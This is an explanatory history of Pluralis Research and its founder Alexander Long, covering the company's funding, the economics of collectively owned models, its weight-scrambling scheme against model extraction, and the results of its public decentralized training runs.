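# Pluralis Research: its founding and history under Alexander Long

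## How Pluralis was founded, staffed and funded

Pluralis Research is a small AI company with roots in Australia. Alexander Long, a machine-learning researcher who came from Amazon, founded and runs it. The company develops methods for training large AI models over the ordinary internet, on machines that belong to many people, and it wants those people to own the resulting model together. Long calls this approach Protocol Learning. He intends it for foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that other developers build products on. A few companies currently make nearly all foundation models, in data centres they own or rent.

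Pluralis Research calls itself a research lab, and so far it has produced papers, code and a handful of public training runs. The main dates below come from Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, from the blog archive of Pluralis Research, and from the list of runs in Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*

- December 2023: Long starts work on Pluralis. He writes its first plan in January 2024.
- 8 July 2024: Long publishes "Decentralized Training Looms", the first essay on the company's blog. Another follows on 13 October.
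- 19 March 2025: Pluralis announces that it has raised $7.6 million.
- September 2025: Pluralis hosts its first public training run, Node0-7.5B, on 36.6 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one).
- May 2026: Pluralis-8B, a much longer run, reaches 531.8 billion tokens.
- July 2026: the company publishes a technical report on Agora, the training system behind Pluralis-8B.
- September 2026: Pluralis-13B, the latest run on the list, tests a rebuilt version of Agora on 62.4 billion tokens.

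### Why slow connections stood in the way

A model of this kind is a stack of layers, each doing arithmetic on the output of the one before it. The weights are the numbers in those layers that training adjusts, and anyone who has all of them can run the model. In each training step, the machines run a batch of text through the layers and measure how wrong the model's predictions were. They then work backward through the layers to compute gradients, which give the direction to adjust each weight.

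Developers divide this work among many processors in two main ways. In data parallelism, each machine or group of machines holds a full copy of the model and works on different data, and the machines average their gradients to keep the copies identical. In pipeline parallelism, developers split the model's layers into stages and put each stage on a different machine, which passes its output (the "activations") to the next stage and later receives gradients back. Big data centres combine both methods and use very fast cables to carry the traffic.

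Home internet connections are orders of magnitude slower than the links in a data centre. According to *Agora*, the company's technical report (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the standard software produces gradients about as large as the model's weights, and averaging them moves roughly twice that volume over every participant's link at every step. For a model with 8.6 billion weights at two bytes each, that is about 34 gigabytes, which would take a quarter of an hour to send at 300 megabits per second. A data centre finishes the whole step in under a second. Pipeline parallelism has the same problem, because hundreds of megabits cross each stage boundary for every small slice of data. Sending 300 megabits takes a second on the same home connection, and the gradients then have to come back.

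With data parallelism, machines can get around the delay by training separately and synchronizing only occasionally. A pipeline cannot avoid the delay, because the machine with the second stage has nothing to work on until the first stage's output arrives. So most people who tried decentralized training, meaning training one model on separately owned machines connected only by the internet, chose data parallelism. That choice limits the size of the model to what one participant can hold. It also gives every participant a complete copy, which Pluralis cannot accept because its business plan depends on nobody having one.

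### Long's route to the problem

Long had worked on quite different subjects. His web page lists a master's degree from TUM in Germany, with a thesis on humanoid robotics, and a 2021 PhD from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) on "External Non-parametric Memory in Deep Learning". An ordinary neural network stores everything it has learned in its weights. A network with an external memory can also retrieve information from a separate store, where developers can add or remove entries without retraining the network.

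*Retrieval Augmented Classification for Long-Tail Visual Recognition* (Long, Yin and colleagues, 2022) is a good example of Long's research. It deals with image recognition where many categories have only a few examples. The system finds the stored images most similar to a new one and combines their labels with the prediction of an ordinary classifier. On the iNaturalist 2018 benchmark it classified 80.2% of images correctly, against 75.2% for the best earlier method at the same image size. Some of that gain came from a better base network, which scored 78.3% without the stored images. The paper lists Long's affiliations as Amazon and UNSW, which supports what his CV says about both.

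At Amazon, Long was an applied scientist working on multimodal foundation models, which handle images and text together. In a blurb for outside use, Pluralis Research says he spent three years in Amazon's "International Machine Learning" group. Long's own page says he was in a team of 14 deep-learning PhDs within the "International Stores Org". These are probably two names for the same part of the company, though Amazon has not confirmed either. In a 2024 interview on The Index Podcast, *AI Governance and Decentralized Training with Alexander Joseph Long*, he said that he joined Amazon straight after his PhD, published research there, and applied it to internal and retail products.

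ML Anthology's index of Alexander Long's publications lists papers on reinforcement learning, image models and lipstick simulation. The earliest one on distributed training, or training across many machines, is a 2024 position paper about the risks of Protocol Learning.

### When the company began, and who objected

Long dates the start of Pluralis to December 2023, and he told the podcast that his interest in the area went back to the end of that year. According to the company's blurb, he founded it "in April". The year must be 2024, because the blurb also mentions an investment that the investor dates to 2024. The company's March 2025 press release, excerpted in Simplify's *Pluralis Research*, gives the date as "early 2024".

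These dates are consistent if Long began the project in December and set up the company, or went full-time, around April. His time at Amazon supports this timeline. Weiss (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI* that Long worked there for more than three years. If he joined in 2021, he was probably still an Amazon employee when he wrote the first plan.

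Long writes that all but one of the researchers he talked to disagreed with his proposal. A senior person at a leading AI lab told a friend that it would "break 'training physics'". Others mistook it for federated learning, an established technique in which many devices train a shared model without giving up their private data or splitting the model. Still others asked why anyone would want to divide up the weights.

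These are Long's own memories of private conversations, published on the day he announced his funding. But his first investors give a similar account. In *Our Investment in Pluralis*, Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma write that the consensus view held decentralized training to be infeasible in practice. There was already published evidence against that view. Pluralis itself credits SWARM Parallelism, a 2023 method, with demonstrating that pipeline training can survive unreliable and mismatched hardware. Long was more modest in the 2024 interview than in his later essay. He said that he had made no technical breakthrough at home by himself, and that he was following an obvious research direction in which early results, including a run with a billion parameters, or weights, looked promising. The general objection to decentralized training no longer holds. *How far can decentralized training over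 the internet scale?*, an outside assessment by Epoch AI, names Pluralis, Prime Intellect and Nous Research as companies that have trained models this way at scale.

### From five people to about fifteen

The first team was a group of Amazon colleagues. Variant, an investment firm that backs crypto projects, described it as five machine-learning PhDs who had all left AI research at Amazon. Brukhman and colleagues name five people: Long, Gil Avraham, Yan Zuo, Sameera Ramasinghe and Thalaiyasingam Ajanthan. Several of them had already written papers with Long, including Ajanthan on the image-retrieval paper and Avraham on the lipstick one. An older web page by Ajanthan lists a PhD from the Australian National University, a postdoc at Oxford and a senior post at Amazon Australia. His research was mainly on optimization algorithms, which are much closer to the problem Pluralis had taken on than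 Long's specialty was.

By March 2025 the group had grown to include seven computer scientists besides Long, all with doctorates or postdoctoral experience, according to Weiss. Long wrote that month that the staff was "solely" machine-learning PhDs and that the core team had done six months of uninterrupted research, so it must have formed around September 2024.

The author lists of the company's papers give a rough idea of its later staffing. The papers from the first half of 2025 on Ajanthan's publications page list the same five people as the CoinFund post. A paper from December 2025 has eight authors, and one for a conference in spring 2026 has nine. The Agora report of July 2026 has twelve: Long, Avraham, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan, Violetta Shevchenko, Hadi Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Karol Pajak, James Snewin, Harry Xi, Rodney O'Donnell, Chamin Hewa Koneputugodage and Shamane Siriwardhana. Zuo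 co-authored the spring 2026 paper but is not listed on the Agora report, though that absence alone does not prove that Zuo left.

The author lists leave some people out. Miahi, who wrote *RL Post-Training on Macs* for the company's blog, is not one of the twelve listed authors. The post describes an experiment in which 14 Macs in four countries helped to train a model. *Pluralis Research*, a profile on the jobs site Built In Melbourne, gave a headcount of 15 in May 2026, roughly double the figure at the time of the funding announcement.

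Outside sources disagree about where Pluralis's staff work. The funding notice FinSMEs' *Pluralis Research Raises $7.6M in Seed Funding* (2025) places the company in Melbourne, while the database entry VCBacked's *Pluralis Research* (2025) places it in New York. The company's own job adverts are better evidence. In Pluralis Research's *Research Scientist*, online in January 2026, the company described a remote team with hubs in San Francisco and Melbourne and said it hired only in Australia and the United States. A later advert, Pluralis Research's *Research Scientist* (2026), dated 1 September, describes people working remotely "across the world", with the main teams in Australia and North America. Neither advert mentions New York, and Pluralis is best described as a remote company with a Melbourne hub.

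### The money and the reasons for it

Pluralis's first outside money was a 2024 pre-seed investment from CoinFund, a crypto investment firm that Jake Brukhman founded and runs. On 19 March 2025, Pluralis announced $7.6 million in funding led by CoinFund and Union Square Ventures (USV). Weiss reported that Topology, Variant, Eden Block and Bodhi Ventures also took part, as did the crypto investor Balaji Srinivasan and Clem Delangue, a cofounder of the AI platform Hugging Face. The investors bought equity and also received a warrant that entitles them to a share of any cryptocurrency Pluralis launches.

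Weiss says the $7.6 million combines pre-seed and seed money, but USV and Long both call the whole sum the seed round. If USV's wording is exact, CoinFund's earlier investment is not included, and Pluralis raised somewhat more in total. Weiss's version is more specific and probably right.

Pluralis had no product when it raised the money. Long told Weiss that he had raised it on the claim that "this team is the right team to try and tackle this problem". Variant put the cost of pretraining a foundation model at tens of millions of dollars, so $7.6 million could pay for researchers and experiments but not for a model that competes with the best. Pluralis would need other people to supply the computers to train one.

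The investors gave overlapping but distinct reasons for backing Pluralis. Brukhman and colleagues emphasized that no participant can extract the full weights. Developers who release a model openly have trouble earning anything from it, because anyone can copy the weights and run them elsewhere. If nobody can copy them, the network can charge for use of the model and pay the people who trained it. Brukhman and colleagues also cited Bitcoin as proof that an open network can gather enormous computing power. Long made the same comparison on the podcast, saying that Bitcoin mining had drawn 20 gigawatts at its peak, while all the AI chips Facebook planned to buy in a year would draw about 200 megawatts. The comparison is good evidence that payment attracts hardware, but weak evidence about training, because Bitcoin miners make independent guesses and hardly need to communicate, while communication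 is the whole difficulty for Pluralis.

USV was more concerned with who controls AI. It wanted to keep advanced models from ending up with a few large companies, and it liked the prospect of researchers earning money from their ideas without owning a data centre or joining a big lab. It also argued that a world with several superintelligent systems is less dangerous than a world with one. USV expected the first collaborative runs "in the coming months", and Node0 followed six months later.

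Variant based its case on crypto. It described a token that Pluralis would give to the people who supply computing power and data, with a claim on the model's future revenue. Long had promised less, telling Fortune only that investors had a warrant in case the company decided to launch a token.

Eighteen months after the funding announcement, there is no public sign that Pluralis has issued a token to which the warrant would apply, or that it has raised more money. In June 2026 VCBacked still listed March 2025 as the date of the last round. In a January 2026 job advert, Pluralis offered key staff "ownership or token allocations". Its September advert offers ownership and does not mention tokens, though this may only be a change in wording.

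## Long's case for models owned by the people who train them

Pluralis needs other people to supply the computers for its models. Long explained why they would do so in the October 2024 essay *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence*, and restated the case more briefly in a March 2025 essay.

### Why contributors would need a share

Long begins with models whose makers publish the weights for free, such as Meta's Llama. Many people call these models open source, which Long thinks is misleading. Ordinary open-source software mainly takes its authors' time, but a foundation model costs millions of dollars to train, so the public gets a free one only when a rich company chooses to give it away. He expects companies to stop doing this. Free weights help a company that is behind win over developers, but as training costs reach hundreds of millions of dollars, the company will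 want its money back.

Long uses the history of Standard Oil to answer the objection that competition might keep AI cheap even if the free models disappeared. When the company started, kerosene cost 26 cents a gallon and its quality varied. Thirty years later it cost 5 cents, the quality was uniform, and Standard Oil had a monopoly. He thinks the big technology companies are in an even stronger position, because they already control the products through which most people will use AI. This is a problem for Pluralis too, because if distribution decides between models of equal quality, a collectively owned model has to be clearly better than its rivals to win customers.

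Long thinks volunteers cannot fill the gap in computing power. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024), a position paper from December, gives the figures. The largest volunteer effort, Folding@home, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion calculations per second) in March 2020, when over two million devices were helping with coronavirus research. The 350,000 H100 chips Meta planned to buy in 2024 would provide about 350 exaFLOPS. The two figures use different number formats, so the ratio is rough, but the difference is very large either way.

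Grants are another option. A coalition of 1,000 researchers used grant funding to train the BLOOM model for about 3 million euros, and released everything. Long objects that the grant-givers then control the research, and that such an award is made only once.

Long sees several problems with paying the people who supply the computers a fixed rate per calculation. Whoever designs the model needs a lot of money up front, which brings back the dependence on rich backers. Small payments across borders are slow, and fees reduce their value. Contributors would also have no financial stake in the model's quality, so they might send in random gradients, which take almost no computation to produce. If contributors are instead paid with a share of the model, the designer needs much less cash, and contributors have a reason to choose training runs for models they expect people to use.

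Giving contributors shares in a model only partly discourages careless work. Someone who owns a thousandth of the model bears a thousandth of the damage from their bad gradients but still earns the full reward for sending them. Long implicitly accepts this when he says that any network that rewards training must also check the work.

### How the shares would work

The shares in this scheme are technical and do not rely on a legal contract. The network runs the model only for someone who presents a credential, and the people who trained the model receive credentials in proportion to their contribution, which they can use or sell. Each credential works once. When a customer uses one, the network absorbs it and issues a new one to the trainers, who can sell it too.

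People who join a training run early take a bigger risk, because nobody knows yet whether the model will be any good. Long therefore suggests adjusting each contribution for risk. One simple way is to weight it by the model's loss, a measure of prediction error that starts high and falls quickly. The model's designers could have the earliest part of the run to themselves, so they would have to pay for some computing to earn their stake.

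In an example with invented numbers, a run has three phases of 1,000 units of compute each, with average losses of 5, 3 and 2. Multiplying each phase's compute by its loss gives 5,000 + 3,000 + 2,000 = 10,000 points in total.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Compute supplied | 100 units, first phase | 100 units, last phase |
| Points | 500 | 200 |
| Share of the model | 5% | 2% |
| Share without the risk adjustment | 3.3% | 3.3% |
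| Income if credentials bring in $1 million a year | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Income if they bring in $100,000 a year | $5,000 | $2,000 |

The income is what remains after paying to run the model. If Ana and Ben each spent $30,000 on computing, then in the good case Ana recovers it within a year and Ben in a year and a half. In the bad case, both probably lose money.

The scheme fails if anyone can copy the weights, as CoinFund also stressed. A copy in an efficient data centre would cost less to run than the network, which would make the credentials nearly worthless. Long therefore required that no person or group be able to extract a usable copy with less compute than training the model from scratch would take. He left the technical details of the credentials to later work.

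### Scrambling the weights

Splitting a model among many machines does not protect it for long. An attacker can join the network, copy one stage, leave, and rejoin under new names until they have copied every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), which Pluralis first circulated in 2025, proposes a way to make stages copied at different times useless together.

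Suppose, using single numbers for simplicity, that the first stage multiplies its output by 5 and the second stage divides its input by 5, so the model as a whole behaves as before. A minute later the two stages do the same with 2, so the first now multiplies by 10 in total and the second divides by 10. If an attacker copied the first stage before this second change and the other stage afterward, the attacker gets numbers half as large as they should be.

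The real method uses matrices. Let V be the last weight matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next. The network picks a random invertible matrix T, replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, and then discards T. The model's output stays the same because (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU. But an attacker who copies the two stages several rounds apart needs the product of all the matrices used in between to make them fit together, and knows only the last of those matrices. For a model with a billion weights, each T has about four million entries. An attacker could combine stages copied one round apart, so newcomers have to wait two rounds.

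Most language models also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These link the scrambling at both ends of a stage, so the attacker needs every stage from within three consecutive rounds. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of success at about (N − 2)(3pR)^S, where N is the number of rounds, p the attacker's fraction of all machines, R the number of copies of each stage and S the number of stages.

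The protection is very strong against small attackers but fails quite suddenly as an attacker's share of the machines grows. Another invented example has 20 stages, 10 copies of each, and a million rounds, which is about a year at one round every 30 seconds. The exact formula behind the estimate gives an attacker with 1% of the machines one chance in 500,000 of succeeding, while an attacker with 3% is almost certain to succeed. The formula assumes that the network reassigns machines at random every round. Long and colleagues would keep each machine in its stage, which makes the attack harder.

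In their tests, scrambling did little harm to the model. After 10,000 rounds on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, perplexity (another measure of prediction error) had changed by less than 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit formats, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable unless the machine also kept a high-precision copy and scrambled that. Scrambling every 30 seconds added about 3% to running time and 10% to memory use. In training runs with three sizes of GPT-2, the final loss stayed within 0.01 of the ordinary result, provided the matrices only rotated or reflected the data. Matrices that also strongly stretched the data ruined the training.

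Long and colleagues then tried to steal a model by taking all the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, scrambled so that neighbouring layers did not match, and repairing them with further training. The scrambled model started out about as bad as an untrained one. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

This falls short of Long's 2024 definition, which called for 100%. Long and colleagues argue that even 10% of the cost of a very large model would be too expensive for attackers, alone or in coalitions. That is probably true of hobbyists, but a large company could afford it and might welcome a 20 to 40% discount on a model it already wanted.

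The percentages also apply only to this one attack. An attacker who sees the same input pass through the network in two different rounds can calculate the missing matrices directly, with much less work. Long and colleagues reply that repeated inputs are very unlikely, and that the network could detect an attacker who planted them. They did not test that defence, and all their experiments were simulations on a single machine.

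The method also does not yet fit the way Pluralis trains its models. It needs an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that does not track squared gradients, which rules out the popular AdamW. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B with AdamW, so that run cannot have used the published method.

Even perfect scrambling would not stop a customer from training a cheaper model on the answers they paid for. Companies with closed models also face this problem and respond with technical limits and licence terms, but it is unclear who would enforce a licence for a model with many owners.

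### Whether such a model is open

People who download open weights can run the model privately, modify it, study its internals and keep it permanently. A customer of Long's network could do none of this. Long replies that an open recipe matters more than the weights for understanding how a model behaves, because anyone can check that nobody planted something harmful in it. In his March 2025 essay, Long called the hidden weights a "single compromise" that keeps all the other benefits of open source.

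Long has a point about existing models, since outsiders cannot inspect Llama's training data. But a training recipe does not show what each of several hundred strangers sent in during a run, and it is of little use to people who cannot afford to follow it. Long himself complains that someone with Llama's code and data would still need millions of dollars for a new training run, and the same would be true of his own models. He answers that anyone with a good idea could recruit trainers by offering them shares, but nobody has yet tried this at scale.

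Long describes AI models as "a fundamental public good with guaranteed access". Economists define a public good as something people can use whether or not they pay, but Long and his colleagues need their network to be able to turn away people who do not pay. Customers would benefit because no single company could refuse them, but they would still need the money to pay for access.

Long's forecast that companies would stop releasing free weights has not come true so far. Two years later, they still release strong models, the best of which come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. Pluralis itself lists research on its website that adapts existing open-weight models. The releases fit Long's explanation that companies give models away when they are behind, and he never said when they would stop. But while they continue, people have little reason to pay for a collectively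 owned model unless it is better than the free ones.

### The Bitcoin comparison

Long's main evidence that payment can attract enough hardware is a comparison with Bitcoin, which he also made on the podcast. In the position paper, he gives more exact figures: Bitcoin mining used an estimated average of 17.12 gigawatts in 2022, about 0.5% of the world's energy consumption, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for Meta's 350,000 H100 chips. He adds that data centre owners could also join a decentralized run, so the hardware would not be limited to home computers.

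He compares electricity use because mining involves no floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic used to train models. This weakens his argument more than he allows, because Bitcoin miners use chips built for a single calculation, and practically none of those 17 gigawatts could have trained a model. Ethereum, which he also mentions, is a better precedent, since people mined it largely on graphics cards until mining ended in 2022.

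A Bitcoin miner can sell the coins the same day, while a trainer in Long's scheme would own part of an unfinished model that may never earn anything. So even if payment attracts hardware, Bitcoin is weak evidence that shares in a model would attract as much.

The data centres have also grown. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) estimates that the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, has a capacity of 946 megawatts. That is about four times the power of Meta's planned purchase, and Bitcoin's 2022 figure is only 18 times larger than Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's earlier assessment found that decentralized training was far behind, with the largest models trained over the internet using 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4.

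### What Pluralis promised and what contributors have received

Pluralis now describes itself less combatively than it did at the start. In July 2024, Long wrote in *Decentralized Training Looms* that the goal was an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the few companies that dominate AI. In March 2025, he set out a three-step plan: work out how to train a split model over slow connections, hold several large training runs that reward contributors with ownership, and let the market produce a model "exceeding current frontier scale".

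On its 2026 website, Pluralis calls itself a research lab and says models should be "owned by the collective". The page opens with a quotation from Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) about who has the power to train AI models and who is "merely subjected to them". The page does not mention censorship or overtaking the frontier. The older essays are still on the site, so this looks like a change of emphasis rather than a new plan.

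Ownership has been part of Pluralis Research's pitch throughout, but there is no public sign that any outside contributor has received it or been paid. Avraham and colleagues describe Protocol Learning as a way to make "collectively owned" models, but they describe contributors getting only a score and a ranking on the run's dashboard. Pluralis links to a leaderboard in its current documentation and mentions neither payments nor shares. Its investors, by contrast, currently have equity and a claim on any future token. Pluralis could later use the contributors' scores to distribute ownership.

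Avraham and colleagues counted 612 distinct clients, identified by internet address, that tried to join Pluralis-8B. The run admitted 208 of them and had room for about 60 machines at a time. Some of the people running these clients may have been hoping for a reward later, so they were not necessarily volunteers in Long's sense. Sixty machines are also far too few to test his claim that volunteers could never supply enough compute for a frontier model.

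## What the public training runs showed

A share in a collectively owned model is worth having only if the network can train a good model over the internet. In July 2024, before Pluralis had trained anything in public, Long argued in *Decentralized Training Looms* that this was possible and that there was "no core technical blocker".

Long answered the objection about slow connections by citing SWARM, the 2023 pipeline method, whose developers had trained a model with 1.3 billion weights over 200 Mbit/s connections at about half the normal speed. He answered the objection that consumer devices are too small for large models by saying that each device only has to hold a layer or so. One layer of Llama 3 70B takes about 2 gigabytes, which fits easily on a consumer graphics card (GPU).

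This was good evidence that small models could be trained this way. Long went further, writing that the same approach could already train a model with a trillion weights if its designers made it very deep. He admitted that nobody knew how the extra depth would affect quality. He also argued that higher training costs hardly matter because customers choose the best model. That argument holds only if the network can gather more computing power than any company.

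### Sending less between the stages

Pluralis made its main technical advance in June 2025 with *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), which changes the model so that its pipeline stages have less data to send each other. Researchers already knew how to compress the gradients that full copies of a model exchange, but the data passed between pipeline stages is harder to compress because errors accumulate from stage to stage.

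Locating a point in a room normally takes three numbers, but two are enough if everyone knows the point is on a particular tabletop. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, which is a list of d numbers for every token. Ramasinghe and colleagues force all these additions to lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, where k is much smaller than d. Let X be the running total minus a part that both machines already know, and let U be a d × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The sender transmits XU, which has k numbers per token, and the receiver recovers X exactly by multiplying by Uᵀ. Gradients are compressed and recovered the same way on the backward pass.

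Avraham and colleagues give the sizes for Pluralis-8B, which has d = 5,120 and handles 4,096 tokens at a time:

- Without compression, each message has 4,096 × 5,120 numbers of 32 bits, or 671 megabits. A 200 Mbit/s connection needs 3.4 seconds to send it.
- With k at about 51, the message shrinks to 6.7 megabits, which takes 0.03 seconds.

A typical machine in the middle of the pipeline spent about 0.28 seconds computing on each batch. Without compression, it would have been idle most of the time.

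Ramasinghe and colleagues reported that models with billions of weights learned as well over 80 Mbit/s connections as in a data centre with links more than 1,000 times faster. Their method loses nothing in transit, but it restricts what the model can learn. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) accepts that the approach is viable but calls the training procedure intrusive, partly because it needs a modified optimizer. Pluralis had removed that requirement by the time of Pluralis-8B, storing the affected weights in their small form from the start, but the restriction on what the model can learn remains.

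### Node0

Pluralis first tried the method in public in September 2025 with Node0-7.5B. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world took part, but he does not say how many were connected at once.

During Node0, machines that held copies of the same stage had to average their gradients at every step, and this often failed. Some machines averaged with only 10% of their peers. Retrying would have taken too long, so the team let training continue with partial averages and corrected the resulting drift by averaging some of the weights every five steps. Slow machines that kept joining and leaving also slowed the whole run, because the software gave new arrivals work first. The team fixed this by putting new arrivals at the back of the queue.

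Node0 processed about five tokens for each of its weights, against 58 for Pluralis-8B, so it was mostly a test of the machinery.

### Pluralis-8B

The most important run so far trained Pluralis-8B from 14 May to 23 June 2026. The model has 8.6 billion weights in 32 layers, which Pluralis split into seven stages. Avraham and colleagues report 500 billion training tokens, while the company reports 531.8 billion on its website, and neither explains the difference.

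Pluralis trained the first 5,000 steps on its own machines and then opened training to the public. Over the run, 176 operators supplied 330 contributor nodes, with about 60 connected at any one time. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second.

The team replaced Node0's averaging at every step with a much lighter method. Every 20 steps, machines in the same stage averaged 5% of their weights while they kept training, so each weight was due to be averaged once every 400 steps. A new machine therefore spent 400 steps absorbing other machines' averages and another 100 warming up its optimizer before its work counted. At roughly 50 seconds per step, this took about seven hours, on top of a median wait of 5.8 hours for clients that got in.

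The run handled unreliable machines well. Contributor nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Around step 40,000 a large group left at once, and the loss recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. In a separate test on a model with about a billion weights, Avraham and colleagues deliberately made machines fail. Training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed the averaging, and recovered after the faulty machines were gone.

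Pluralis-8B was also fairly efficient, processing 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations that its GPUs could theoretically perform. Pluralis's dashboard lists 6.74 for Llama 3.1 8B on eight H100 chips in a data centre, so the public run reached about 63% of the centralized figure. That is somewhat better than the half speed Long cited in 2024, and the model was more than six times larger. But the measure covers only GPUs, leaving out the machines that ran about 745 "trainers", the programs that carried every message from one stage to the next.

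### Who took part and who was in charge

Pluralis used a service called the Authorizer to decide who could join. It checked each machine's hardware, connection and software, assigned the machine to a stage, and issued a short-lived credential that Pluralis could decline to renew. Contributors needed a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM, a 200 Mbit/s connection and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis warned in *Agora Client*, its joining instructions for the run, that it routinely rejected machines outside North America.

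Few of the contributors' machines can have been ordinary home computers. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of memory, many times what a gaming PC has, and by late June the most common GPU was the L40S, a data-centre model. The joining instructions also explain how to rent a suitable machine. So the run is good evidence that scattered, rented servers can train a model together, but it shows little about whether idle home computers could.

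Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. It ran the first stage on 8 machines and the last on 16, with no contributors in either, and kept 4 machines in each of the five middle stages. That makes 8 + 16 + (5 × 4) = 44 machines. The machines in the first and last stages had a rated capacity of about 504 teraFLOPS each (a teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second). If all of Pluralis's machines were alike, the calculation is:

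| | Capacity in teraFLOPS |
|---|---|
| Whole network, steps 20,000 to 30,000 | 39,749 |
| Pluralis: 44 machines × 504 | about 22,170 |
| Left for contributors | about 17,580, or 44% |

If Pluralis used slower L40S cards in the middle stages, the contributors' share rises to 51%. But the middle stages used less of their capacity than the two ends did, so contributors did about 35% of the arithmetic, assuming their machines used the same fraction of their capacity as Pluralis's in the same stage. Their share was also much smaller as the run was opening on 19 May, when the dashboard showed 8%.

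Avraham and colleagues write that with Agora "no single party ever possesses the full weights". Contributors to Pluralis-8B could not collect the whole model even by rejoining many times, because they never had access to the first and last stages. Pluralis itself apparently did have the full weights, since it had machines in every stage and saved the weights to cloud storage every 500 steps. After Node0, Snewin wrote that the team wanted to be able to move such saved copies into ordinary data-centre software for testing and fine-tuning.

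Pluralis acknowledges that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes" (Avraham et al.). For example, only Pluralis's machines computed the averages, because a contributor who left halfway through could have spoiled them. The run showed that many parties can train a split model, but it did not test whether they can do so without a central operator or whether a model can exist without anyone holding all of it.

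It also did not show that an open network can withstand sabotage. The Authorizer was meant to keep out altered software, but in a May 2026 overview of Agora, Pluralis Research listed defences against participants who deliberately disrupt training as "not yet implemented".

### How good the model is

Pluralis-8B finished with a training loss of 2.41, equivalent to picking the next token from about 11 equally likely options. Avraham and colleagues found that a reference run on a conventional cluster had only a slightly lower loss.

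The reference run lasted 27,000 steps, less than half as long as the public run, and used the same compression and sparse averaging. Comparing the two is therefore a fair test of how much training on unreliable, scattered machines worsened the model, and it did so very little. But this comparison doesn't show how much better an ordinary model would have been with the same data. The evidence on that comes from other experiments. Snewin says that "Subspace Networks" found similar performance to standard models at 8 billion weights, and that people outside Pluralis have reproduced the method at 1 billion. Neither experiment compares Pluralis-8B itself with an uncompressed model.

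The technical report has no benchmark scores. Pluralis built a panel for them into its dashboard, but the panel was still empty on 19 May, five days into the run.

The run also stopped early. Pluralis had planned its learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, over 154,900 steps, almost exactly one pass through the 1.3 trillion tokens of the dataset, FineWeb-Edu. Training ended after 60,000 steps, and finishing the schedule would have taken about eight more weeks at the same speed. Avraham and colleagues do not say why it ended, but they describe the goal as testing the system rather than producing a state-of-the-art model, so Pluralis may have had the results it wanted. The learning rate was still at about 63% of its peak. Loss usually falls further as developers lower the rate, so the model could probably have reached a loss below 2.41.

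### Pluralis-13B

In September 2026, Pluralis used a larger model to test a rebuilt version of Agora. The old version had two bottlenecks. Every message between stages had to go through a trainer, and the distributed directory that machines used to find each other became about ten times slower when contributors joined Pluralis-8B.

According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, machines now send their output directly to a machine in the next stage. The directory has moved to a central service on infrastructure that Pluralis owns. These changes make data flow less centralized but coordination more centralized, although Avraham and colleagues had said their general goal was a protocol with no central orchestration.

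Pluralis Research gives no loss or benchmark scores for Pluralis-13B, which was still the latest run on its list in November 2026. On its home page that month, the company said open training runs were under way but did not name a new one.

### A larger run with full copies

At least one open training run in 2026 was larger than Pluralis-8B. In March, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) described a model with 72 billion weights that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system rewarded participants for useful work.

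Covenant-72B used data parallelism, so every participant held a full copy of the model. Each trained its copy for 30 steps and then shared a summary of the changes, compressed by a factor of more than 146. A validator tested a sample of these contributions by checking whether they improved the model's predictions. This check is a more direct defence against bad contributions than anything Pluralis has used in its runs.

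| | Pluralis-8B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8.6 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 500 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Operations | 3.08 × 10²² | about 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Minimum hardware | one 24-gigabyte GPU | eight B200 data-centre GPUs |
| What a participant held | one stage | the whole model |
| Finished weights | apparently held by Pluralis | free to download |

The number of training operations for Covenant-72B is an estimate, based on the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. It is about 15 times the number for Pluralis-8B.

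Lidin and colleagues also published benchmark scores. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on almost twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these scores are far from the current frontier, but Pluralis has not published comparable results for any of its public runs.

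Training runs that give each participant a full copy of the model have so far reached a larger scale than runs that split the model among participants. This weakens the case for splitting as a way to scale up. But splitting lets people take part with much cheaper hardware, and Pluralis's business plan depends on splitting.

### How far this could grow

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would use about 3,200 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B and about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B. The 1,000-fold gap that Epoch AI found earlier lies between these two figures.

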